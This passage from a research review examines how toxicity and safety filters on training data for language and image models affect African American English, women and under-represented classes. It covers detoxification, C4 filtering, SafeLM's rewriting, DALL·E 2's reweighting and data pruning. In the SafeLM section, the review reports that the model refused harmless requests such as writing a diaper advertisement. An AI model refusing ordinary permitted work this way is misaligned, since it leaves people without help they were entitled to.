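*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tests four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI had already trained. The first is to fine-tune the model on online comments that people had labelled nontoxic. The other three are applied while the model generates text. PPLM adjusts the model's internal activations at each step to lower the score a toxicity classifier gives them. GeDi combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic comments. Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one a classifier rates least toxic.

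Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim", raising loss by about 0.7 and 1.5 respectively. GeDi's steering strength is adjustable. With steering off, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on the same tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme case, since GeDi's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite and the main comparison used a far weaker one.

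They also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. All four methods made the output less toxic but worse in other ways, especially when the prompt was in African American English. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject after these prompts. Crowdworkers chose GeDi's continuation as more relevant than GPT-2's half as often for these prompts as for those in white-aligned English.

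Xu and colleagues blamed the labelled comments, which all four methods depend on. The labels have the same bias against the dialect that Sap and colleagues found in hate-speech datasets. Many comments that mention minorities are also real attacks on them, so a classifier learns to treat the mentions themselves as signs of toxicity. These problems explain why such different methods failed in the same way. The paper provides little evidence about pretraining filters, because even the fine-tuned model had already learned from unfiltered text. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite it in their survey as a study of detoxified training data.

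### Filtering the training data

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, one on C4 and three on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, scored above a threshold. C4 had already been through the blocklist, so they measured the effect of adding a second filter. They also tried PPLM and an output filter that generates up to four continuations.

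The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored as toxic.

| Method | Documents kept | After nontoxic prompts | After toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Training filter, threshold 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Training filter, threshold 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Training filter, threshold 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| PPLM | 100% | 25% | 76% |
| Output filter | 100% | 5% | 31% |
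| Strictest training filter and output filter | 22% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter and required no retraining. Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after strong detoxification the reduction was smaller than the drop in Perspective scores. At that level, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

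The strictest training filter made the model much worse overall. Its loss was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic. Some of this damage may come from training on less text, since Welbl and colleagues compared the filtered models with one trained on all of C4, not with one trained on a random 22% of it.

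The damage was also uneven across groups. The unfiltered model had a higher loss on African American tweets than on white-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Before filtering, loss was almost identical on Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors (3.414 and 3.412), but afterward it was higher for actresses. Of the ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Scarcity in the original data can't easily explain that increase, since the unfiltered model predicted text about this group best.

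Output filtering looks much fairer by this measure, raising loss by between 0.09 and 0.13 for every gender and ethnic group. But loss is a poor way to detect bias in an output filter. Suppose the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. It then divides the probability of producing that text by at most 1/ε, and averaging over the text's n tokens gives:

rise in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

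A filter that blocked 99% of texts about women and accepted all others would raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.046. The loss would barely change, even though users would hardly ever see a text about a woman. People have to read the output to find this kind of bias. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers found that output filtering made the model go off topic more often after prompts in African American English.

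### Less abuse for the same groups

Minorities are often the targets of toxic text, so they also stand to gain from a model that produces less of it. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and measured how often at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. The strictest training filter cut this rate from 72% to 22% for African American English and from 59% to 14% for white-aligned English. Human raters also judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned ones. The standard errors, between 0.02 and 0.04, are too large to tell from these ratings which dialect had the larger drop.

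A speaker of African American English would therefore get less abuse from the filtered model, but the model would also be worse at predicting their dialect. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the alternatives. The output filter removed more toxicity without making the model worse at predicting the dialect, and a developer who finds that an output filter is biased can replace it without retraining the model. The case for filtering the training data is stronger when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can then switch off the output filter.

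### Question answering and recognising abuse

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how toxicity filtering affects a model's general abilities. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data, including a version of C4 without the blocklist. They fine-tuned the models on each task before testing them, so that any consistent difference between models would come from pretraining.

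| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity (removes the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |

Stricter toxicity filters made the models generate less toxic text but answer questions worse. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may explain the drop, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because in their results the strictest quality filter removed more text and still improved the answers. The text that scored as toxic seems to have been more useful than average. In the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, books had the most profanity and sexual content but were also among the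 sources with the highest quality scores.

Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, while the inverse filter gave the best results on every test of this. Welbl and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. A classifier built on their strictest model scored 0.73 instead of 0.78 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Filtering makes a model less likely to insult people, but weaker detection may be a second harm to the groups that filtering is meant to protect, because websites use language models to find and remove abuse.

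A later experiment suggests that training a model on some abusive text can even make its toxicity easier to suppress. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports on versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, trained on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the models more toxic before steering but less toxic after it. The paper proposes that a model trained on a lot of abuse represents it more distinctly, which makes the model easier to steer away from it. Since 4chan posts are often real abuse, the result is an argument against deleting toxic text in general, and does not directly address harmless dialect that a classifier mistakes for toxic text.

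### Dialect gaps in current models

Welbl and colleagues appear to have published the only experiment in which models were trained with and without a toxicity filter and then tested on a dialect. Newer studies show that the gap between dialects persists, but they test finished models whose developers filtered the data in different and often undisclosed ways.

The broadest of these is *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026). Yang took about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both Standard American and African American English, and looked for differences at every stage of a model's development:

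| Stage | Finding for African American English |
|---|---|
| Splitting text into tokens | 0.07 more tokens per word, measured on tweets |
| Pretraining | Loss higher by 0.56 on average in nine open models |
| Reward models | Preference for or against the dialect changes with the task |
| Answering | Accuracy 3.1 percentage points lower |

The gap in accuracy appeared in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Yang also fed the models text one character at a time to test whether the gap came from how they split words. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so it must come at least partly from what the models had learned.

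Yang's most surprising result is that changing a problem's dialect can alter a model's gradient more than switching to an unrelated problem. If the model learned the same thing from both dialect versions, their gradients would be similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard American English. Deleting 15% of a problem's characters gave 0.36. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and shared its formal style, which may have raised their similarity.

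Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues) tested reward models for bias against African American English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), their accuracy fell by an average of 4% on text in the dialect. Yang found a less consistent pattern. Eight of ten reward models had a measurable dialect preference, but on average they favoured Standard American English for programming problems and African American English for planning. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to repair a gap left by pretraining, and it may widen the gap.

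This evidence doesn't show how much of the gap comes from filtering. Yang trained no models and says the experiments can't identify when the disparities arise. *Dialect vs Demographics* attributes models' poor grasp of the dialect directly to its scarcity in training data and says that filters remove it, but supports this with document counts, not a training experiment.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that accuracy fell by up to 20% when researchers rephrased questions in non-standard dialects. In several dialects, three grammatical features explained most of the drop. One was leaving out "is", an omission that became much rarer in C4's African American documents after the blocklist. This fits the idea that filters contribute to the errors, but African American English was scarce before any filtering, and that alone might explain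 them.

### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A developer who wants to keep the information in a harmful document can hide only the worst tokens from the model, or have another model rewrite the document. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took the second approach with a model of 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. They prepared the data in four steps:

1. **Scoring.** A small classifier and a language model each scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counted. This catches more harmful pages but also misjudges more harmless ones. One model they tried as a scorer gave 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure".
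2. **Rephrasing.** Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, adding explanations of why the content was sensitive.
3. **Refusals and moral education.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Llama then turned these conversations into articles about the ethics involved.
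4. **Tagging.** A special marker, inserted at 5% of the positions in unsafe text, taught the model to associate it with harm. When SafeLM writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam discards the half of the candidate continuations that the marker is most likely to follow.

Maini and colleagues then trained each version of the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. After this training, almost every attack failed, whatever the pretraining data. Differences between the versions appeared after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, because this fine-tuning causes safety drift.

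| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | – | – |

Deleting every page with a score above 0 made the model less safe than leaving the data alone. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a 2026 follow-up from the same group, Sam, Goyal and colleagues again found that a model pretrained only on safe pages was the least safe before any further training. These results are consistent with the 2021 finding that filtering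 reduces toxic output, because complying with a harmful request and using offensive language are different failures, and a developer could fix one while worsening the other.

The average benchmark score hardly changed, but it's less clear whether rewriting preserves facts. In the first paper, the models trained on rephrased pages did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the one trained only on safe pages. In the second, the model that saw rewritten data from the start scored 12.7% and the safe-only model scored 6.0%. Rewriting can remove facts, as an example from Maini and colleagues shows. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child, and the opening exchange mentions racism but not the city, the year or that the victims were Black.

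SafeLM may also refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to write an advertisement for diapers. These two examples don't establish how often SafeLM refuses such requests.

### Whether rewriting keeps a dialect

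Rewriting should preserve more text about a minority than deletion does, if the rewriting model keeps the details. It may not preserve text written in a minority's dialect, because the model replaces the wording that makes up the dialect. Nobody appears to have tested whether a rephrased training corpus keeps its dialects.

Experiments on related tasks suggest that a language model detoxifying text would remove many of its dialect features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six models, and all of them favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the text began in African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models asked to convert text between African American and mainstream English routinely failed to preserve its meaning and tone. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*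 (2026) applied a classifier that guesses an author's native language to academic abstracts. After language models rewrote the abstracts, the classifier recognised as few as 11% of the British ones in one set. It identified more of the American ones correctly than before, apparently because the rewriting had made the English more American. Academic prose is already close to standard English, so an informal dialect has more features that rewriting could remove.

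Telling the rewriting model to keep the dialect may not be enough. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that shifting models' activations along a direction corresponding to dialect changed the models' preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did. A developer could try this with a rewriting model, but the model might only imitate the dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites studies in which speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used, and African American users found AI writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they tried to copy it.

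Tagging avoids this problem because it leaves the original words in place. But if the scorer mistakes a dialect for harmful text, the model will learn to associate the dialect with the warning marker, and SafeBeam will steer the model away from writing in that dialect.

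## DALL·E 2's image filter: fewer pictures of women, and the repair

Stranisci and Hardmeier found few language model developers who had tried to limit their filters' effect on minorities. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had tried to limit a filter's effect on women in the training data for DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI deleted violent and sexual images before training, found that this made women rarer in the data, and gave some of the remaining images extra weight to compensate.

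### A filter set to catch nearly everything

OpenAI built its own classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. Its staff defined each category and collected a few hundred images that belonged in it and a few hundred that didn't. They then added harder examples in two ways. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the classifier flagged at a very low threshold, most of which were harmless. To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to misclassify, and searched the whole collection for similar images.

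OpenAI then set the final thresholds to remove nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many good ones. It reasoned that a developer can always add new abilities to a model by fine-tuning it, but that removing something the model has already learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, which must be at least ten million images, and most of these did not violate the company's content policy.

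To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered model produced less explicit and violent material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

### How much rarer women became

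The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could compare word frequencies before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If these are changes in each word's share of the captions, filtering removed about 18% of the uses of "woman" and 11% of the uses of "man", because the dataset also shrank by 5%.

On either reading, men gained only about 9% relative to women. If 80% of the pictures of chief executives had shown men before filtering, a shift of that size would have raised the figure to about 81%. The average change is therefore too small to explain why a model would draw almost only men. The filter may have removed unusually many pictures of businesswomen, or the model may exaggerate imbalances in its training data. OpenAI gave no counts for the "a ceo" images, so it is hard to tell how typical the example is.

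OpenAI offered two explanations for why the filter removed a larger share of the pictures of women. The dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, so even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this. The two causes are hard to separate with such a cautious threshold, because a filter that removes swimwear along with pornography will remove more pictures of women if the web has more pictures of women in swimwear.

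Other image classifiers do make the second kind of mistake. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three widely used classifiers for sexual and other unsuitable images. The classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also made more mistakes on people who were younger or had lighter skin. OpenAI built its own classifiers, so the audit supports the company's second explanation only by analogy.

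### Making the remaining images count more

OpenAI repaired the imbalance by reweighting the data, making some of the remaining examples count more in training to offset what the filter had removed. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) developed a similar method for a different problem. They had a large, unbalanced dataset and a small reference dataset with the mix of people they wanted a model to reproduce. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, used its output to estimate how under-represented each image in the large dataset was, and weighted the images accordingly. On photographs of celebrities, training with these weights reduced bias by up to 34.6% on average compared with simpler methods.

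OpenAI used its own unfiltered dataset as the reference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets in equal numbers.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset.
3. Give each image in the filtered dataset a weight of P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image). If the first probability is 0.8, the second is 0.2 and the weight is 4.
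4. Multiply the image's loss by its weight during training.

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. The filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. With 100 of each animal at the start, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Before filtering | After filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
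| Cats | 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Dogs | 100 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 37.5 |

Each remaining dog counts twice as much as each remaining cat, so the two animals are back in balance.

The classifier has to be weak for this to work. If it estimates its probabilities well, the weight of an image is equal to:

weight = share of all images kept / share of similar images kept

Here "similar" images are those that the classifier can't distinguish. If it can recognise only cats and dogs, a dog's weight is 37.5% / 25%, or 1.5. If the classifier could reproduce the filter's decisions exactly, the share kept among images similar to any remaining image would be 100%, because they would all have passed the filter. Every weight would then be 0.375, and the correction would disappear. OpenAI avoided this by using a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on top of a small version of CLIP,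 a model that represents images and text as vectors. The probe was meant to recognise broad categories that the filter had thinned out, but not to predict with certainty whether the filter would remove any particular image.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights, and it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. Most other words OpenAI checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. Nobody had to label the images by gender or decide in advance which groups to protect, as a group quota (a fixed share of examples kept from each group) would require.

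This repair is meant only to undo the filter's effect. The unfiltered model already generated more men than women as chief executives, and a perfect correction would restore that imbalance. OpenAI addressed the original imbalance separately in July 2022 with a system-level technique, announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. After the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

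### What reweighting cannot restore

Reweighting restores a group's share of the training signal but not the deleted pictures. In the example, 25 dogs count as much as 50 cats, but the model still trains on only 25 different dogs. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of different examples, so even with every dog's weight doubled, the model's estimate of the average dog is about twice as uncertain as it would be with all 100.

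That calculation assumes that the filter deleted pictures of dogs at random. If it mainly deleted pictures of dogs on beaches, the remaining pictures of dogs indoors count double, and the model will mostly learn to draw dogs indoors. In the same way, a developer could restore the frequency of "woman" and still be missing most pictures of women swimming or dancing. OpenAI's word counts would not reveal this, because they measure how often a word appears, not what the pictures show.

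Choi and colleagues assume that every kind of image in the reference dataset has at least some chance of appearing in the unbalanced one. A safety filter is meant to remove every image of certain kinds, which would break this assumption. According to a caption from OpenAI's account, quoted by Bouchard in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, the filtered model almost never drew guns when the prompt was "military protest". If no pictures of armed protests remain in the training data, a developer can't make up for the loss by giving such pictures extra weight.

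Large weights can also make a model copy its training images. OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced training images, and that all the reproduced images had many near-duplicates in the dataset. Doubling an image's weight has much the same effect as including it twice. The risk is small for DALL·E 2's pictures of women, which needed only about 9% more weight than pictures of men. The risk grows with the removal ratio and the removal rate. To offset C4's blocklist, a document in African American English would need about 1.6 times the weight of one in white-aligned English.

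Reweighting may also undo some of the filter's safety benefit. The largest weights go to the remaining images that look most like the deleted ones. Many of these are harmless pictures of women, but some will be explicit images that the filter missed, and the model learns more from those too. OpenAI compared the reweighted model with the unfiltered one on the biased examples but did not report whether reweighting also led to more explicit pictures.

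### Loosening the filters for DALL·E 3

For its next model, OpenAI changed the filters themselves, as it reports in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). It relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more training data and, according to OpenAI, reduced the model's bias against drawing women. The company repeated both of its earlier explanations for that bias but published no removal rates.

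OpenAI could relax the filters partly because it had other defences. ChatGPT can refuse a request before it reaches DALL·E 3, and classifiers check both the prompt and the finished image. If an image looks sexual, the system draws it again while steering away from whatever triggered the classifier. With this in place, OpenAI found that only 0.7% of prompts designed to provoke unintended sexual images succeeded. Like the output filter that Welbl and colleagues tested on text, this approach suits a company that runs the model on its own servers. However, Stability AI also relaxed its filtering, even though users can download its image models and run them without such checks. In December 2022, its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* listed "less restrictive dataset filtering" among the changes from version 2.0, released only weeks earlier.

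We can't tell from OpenAI's later figures how much the looser filters improved the representation of women. In early tests of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that its images of people tended to show white, young women. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that for prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and GPT-4o's image generator did so 79% of the time. The DALL·E 3 results are hard to compare because the early testers chose their own prompts, the later evaluation used a fixed set, and OpenAI had meanwhile tuned the way ChatGPT rewrites requests before DALL·E 3 receives them. Isolating the filter's effect would require another pair of models like the two versions of GLIDE.

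### An audit of a public image dataset

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, says the company still uses safety classifiers on its training data, but gives no removal rates for any group. Outsiders can measure such rates only on public datasets. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) did so for DataComp, a research project that builds datasets of images and captions from Common Crawl. DataComp's makers first used classifiers to remove explicit material, then used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption and kept the best-matching 30%. Hong and colleagues audited this second step, which filters for quality, not safety.

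They ran commercial software that guesses gender from faces on about 11,000 images that each contained one face. The software labelled 42.1% more images male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. These figures imply that the filter removed about 75% of the images labelled female and 71% of those labelled male. The ratio between those rates is only 1.05, but the share of images labelled female fell from 41% to 38%. Women became about 13% rarer relative to men, a larger shift than the captions showed for OpenAI's safety filter. Among the youngest people, the filter kept more of the images labelled female, but above the age of 20 it kept more of those labelled male.

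Language made a bigger difference. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, compared with 30% of all pairs, so the share of pairs with English captions rose from 35.5% to about 57%. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give a good caption in another language a low score. Hong and colleagues also found that the filter was less likely to keep captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" than those with other identity words, much as Dodge and colleagues had found for C4's blocklist. CLIP was not trained to detect offensive content, so a developer who replaces a safety filter with a quality filter may still lose the same groups' data.

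The earlier safety classifiers had missed some of the material they were meant to remove. In a sample of about 400,000 pairs, Hong and colleagues found 211 with sexually explicit captions. The CLIP filter then removed 200 of these, but it kept a quarter of all pairs from websites classed as pornographic, extremist or otherwise unsuitable. The researchers did not train a model on the data, so it is unknown how these shifts would affect the pictures a model generates.

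### Retraining the classifier

A developer who suspects that a classifier is biased can also retrain it to stop flagging a group's harmless examples. Unlike reweighting, this keeps those examples in the dataset. The most detailed recent test concerns the prompts users type into image generators, not training data. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original. They ran the prompts through three safety filters: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table shows the results for Standard American English and three of the five dialects.

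| Filter | Error | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | harmless prompts flagged | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| NSFW-T | harmful prompts missed | 28.4% | 11.9% | 23.9% | 26.8% |
| LatentGuard | harmless prompts flagged | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| LatentGuard | harmful prompts missed | 62.7% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 58.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | harmless prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
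| OpenAI moderation | harmful prompts missed | 70.0% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in Standard American English, but only half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any variety, and missed slightly more harmful prompts in dialect. Kim and colleagues count LatentGuard's higher flag rate on harmful dialect prompts as a bias, though flagging those prompts is correct.

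They also tested whether the filters were reacting to unfamiliar text in general. They added typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP's representation of each had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. The errors changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by less than half a percentage point, so the classifier seems to respond to features of the dialects themselves. The control is imperfect because NSFW-T does not use CLIP, and the two kinds of change may not be equally unfamiliar to it.

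Kim and colleagues then retrained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T, varying the mix of dialects but not the number of training prompts. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. Balanced sampling divides the prompts into 12 groups, harmful and harmless for each of the six varieties, and draws roughly equal numbers from each group for every batch. GroupDRO uses the same batches but minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. In the table, the false-alarm gap is the average difference between a dialect and Standard American English in the share of harmless prompts flagged.

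| Standard American share of training prompts | Method | Worst-group accuracy | False-alarm gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 99.5% | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 99.5% | Balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 99.5% | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 |
| 99% | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| One sixth (all varieties equal) | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 |

The classifier trained only on Standard American English averaged 95% accuracy, which hid its 68% accuracy on the worst group. Training on equal shares of each variety removed the gap. Ordinary training almost closed it once dialect examples made up just 1% of the data, or roughly 40 prompts (about eight per dialect).

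The case for the special training methods is weaker. Kim and colleagues conclude that balanced sampling accounts for most of GroupDRO's benefit, but at 99.5% the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was between 17 and 20 percentage points over ten training runs. Even the 6-point advantage of balanced sampling over ordinary training could be chance.

The task was probably also easier than filtering real text or images. The harmless prompts all began as captions from one dataset, which GPT-5.4 expanded with photographic terms such as "35mm lens", while the harmful ones came from a different collection, so a classifier could score well by telling the two styles apart. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect versions for training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. A developer filtering web data would need examples written or labelled by people from the group, and probably more than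 eight.

The equivalent for an image filter like DALL·E 2's would be to train the classifier on many more harmless pictures of women. That would correct a biased classifier, but it would not help if the web contains more sexual pictures of women than of men.

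## Pruning training sets by difficulty: results for the worst-off classes

Unlike the filters described so far, which delete examples because of their content, data pruning deletes examples to save computation, on the theory that a model learns little from many of them. Some recent safety filters use the same scores as pruning, such as the gradient norm. Researchers have measured how pruning affects the classes on which a model performs worst, which few have done for safety filters.

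### Four scores for difficulty

Most pruning methods begin by training a model on the whole dataset, often only briefly, and using it to score each example. The developer then deletes the lowest-scoring examples and trains a new model on the rest. Four scores are common:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Forgetting count | How many times during training the model goes from classifying the example correctly to classifying it wrongly |
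| GraNd | The gradient norm early in training, averaged over several training runs |
| EL2N | The distance ‖p − y‖₂ between the model's predicted probabilities p and the correct label y, also early in training |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | How much the probability of the correct label fluctuates during training |

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced the GraNd and EL2N scores. It showed that if an example is left out of a training step, the rate at which the loss on any other example falls changes by at most a constant times the omitted example's gradient norm. An example with a small gradient therefore has little influence on the rest. An example with a large gradient may also have little influence, because large gradients from different examples can cancel out.

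In the formula for EL2N, the label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one wrong class 0.1, the score is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. If it gives the correct class 0.1 and the wrong class 0.9, the score is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. Paul and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, without losing accuracy.

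Dynamic Uncertainty works differently. As Cho, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, define it, the score is the standard deviation of the correct label's probability over a few consecutive epochs (passes through the data), averaged over the whole of training. Suppose a model gives the correct labels of three images these probabilities over four epochs:

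| Image | Probability of the correct label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Uncertain | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Hard | 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01 |

EL2N would rank the hard image highest and keep it. Dynamic Uncertainty gives it about the same score as the easy one and deletes both. Deleting the hard image can be useful if it is mislabelled, but a class the model never learns will also have low scores throughout.

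Kwok and colleagues found that a wide range of difficulty scores, including forgetting counts, GraNd and EL2N, were strongly correlated, and that a single underlying factor explained most of their variation.

### High average accuracy with whole classes missing

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DROP*, tested how pruning by these scores affects individual classes. They pruned four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Besides average accuracy, they reported worst-class accuracy, the gap between the best and worst classes, and the standard deviation across classes.

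Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy of any pruning method on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but did very badly on all three measures of inequality between classes. When Vysogorets and colleagues used it to cut CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, it deleted all or nearly all of some classes. With so little data kept, it tended to delete the most examples from the classes on which a model trained on all the data already performed worst.

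Results from Cho and colleagues show when a developer would miss the problem. They measured average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a different network, which scored 78.9% when trained on all the data:

| Method | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.2% | 71.7% | 64.9% | 45.1% |
| Forgetting | 77.5% | 70.9% | 49.7% | 26.9% |
| EL2N | 77.1% | 69.0% | 34.6% | 8.9% |
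| Dynamic Uncertainty | 77.7% | 74.2% | 64.3% | 34.6% |

At 90%, Dynamic Uncertainty was ten points worse than random deletion, so a developer would notice the problem. At 50%, it had the best average of the four, and only a breakdown by class would show which classes it had harmed.

Accuracy fell furthest with EL2N, though it keeps the hardest examples. Paul and colleagues had seen a similar collapse and suggested that a small set of very difficult examples covers the data badly and may leave out an entire subpopulation found in the test data. Cho and colleagues avoid most of the collapse by including more easy examples as they delete more data. With 90% of the data deleted, this raised accuracy from 34.4% to 54.5% when they used their own score.

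### Light pruning can help weak classes

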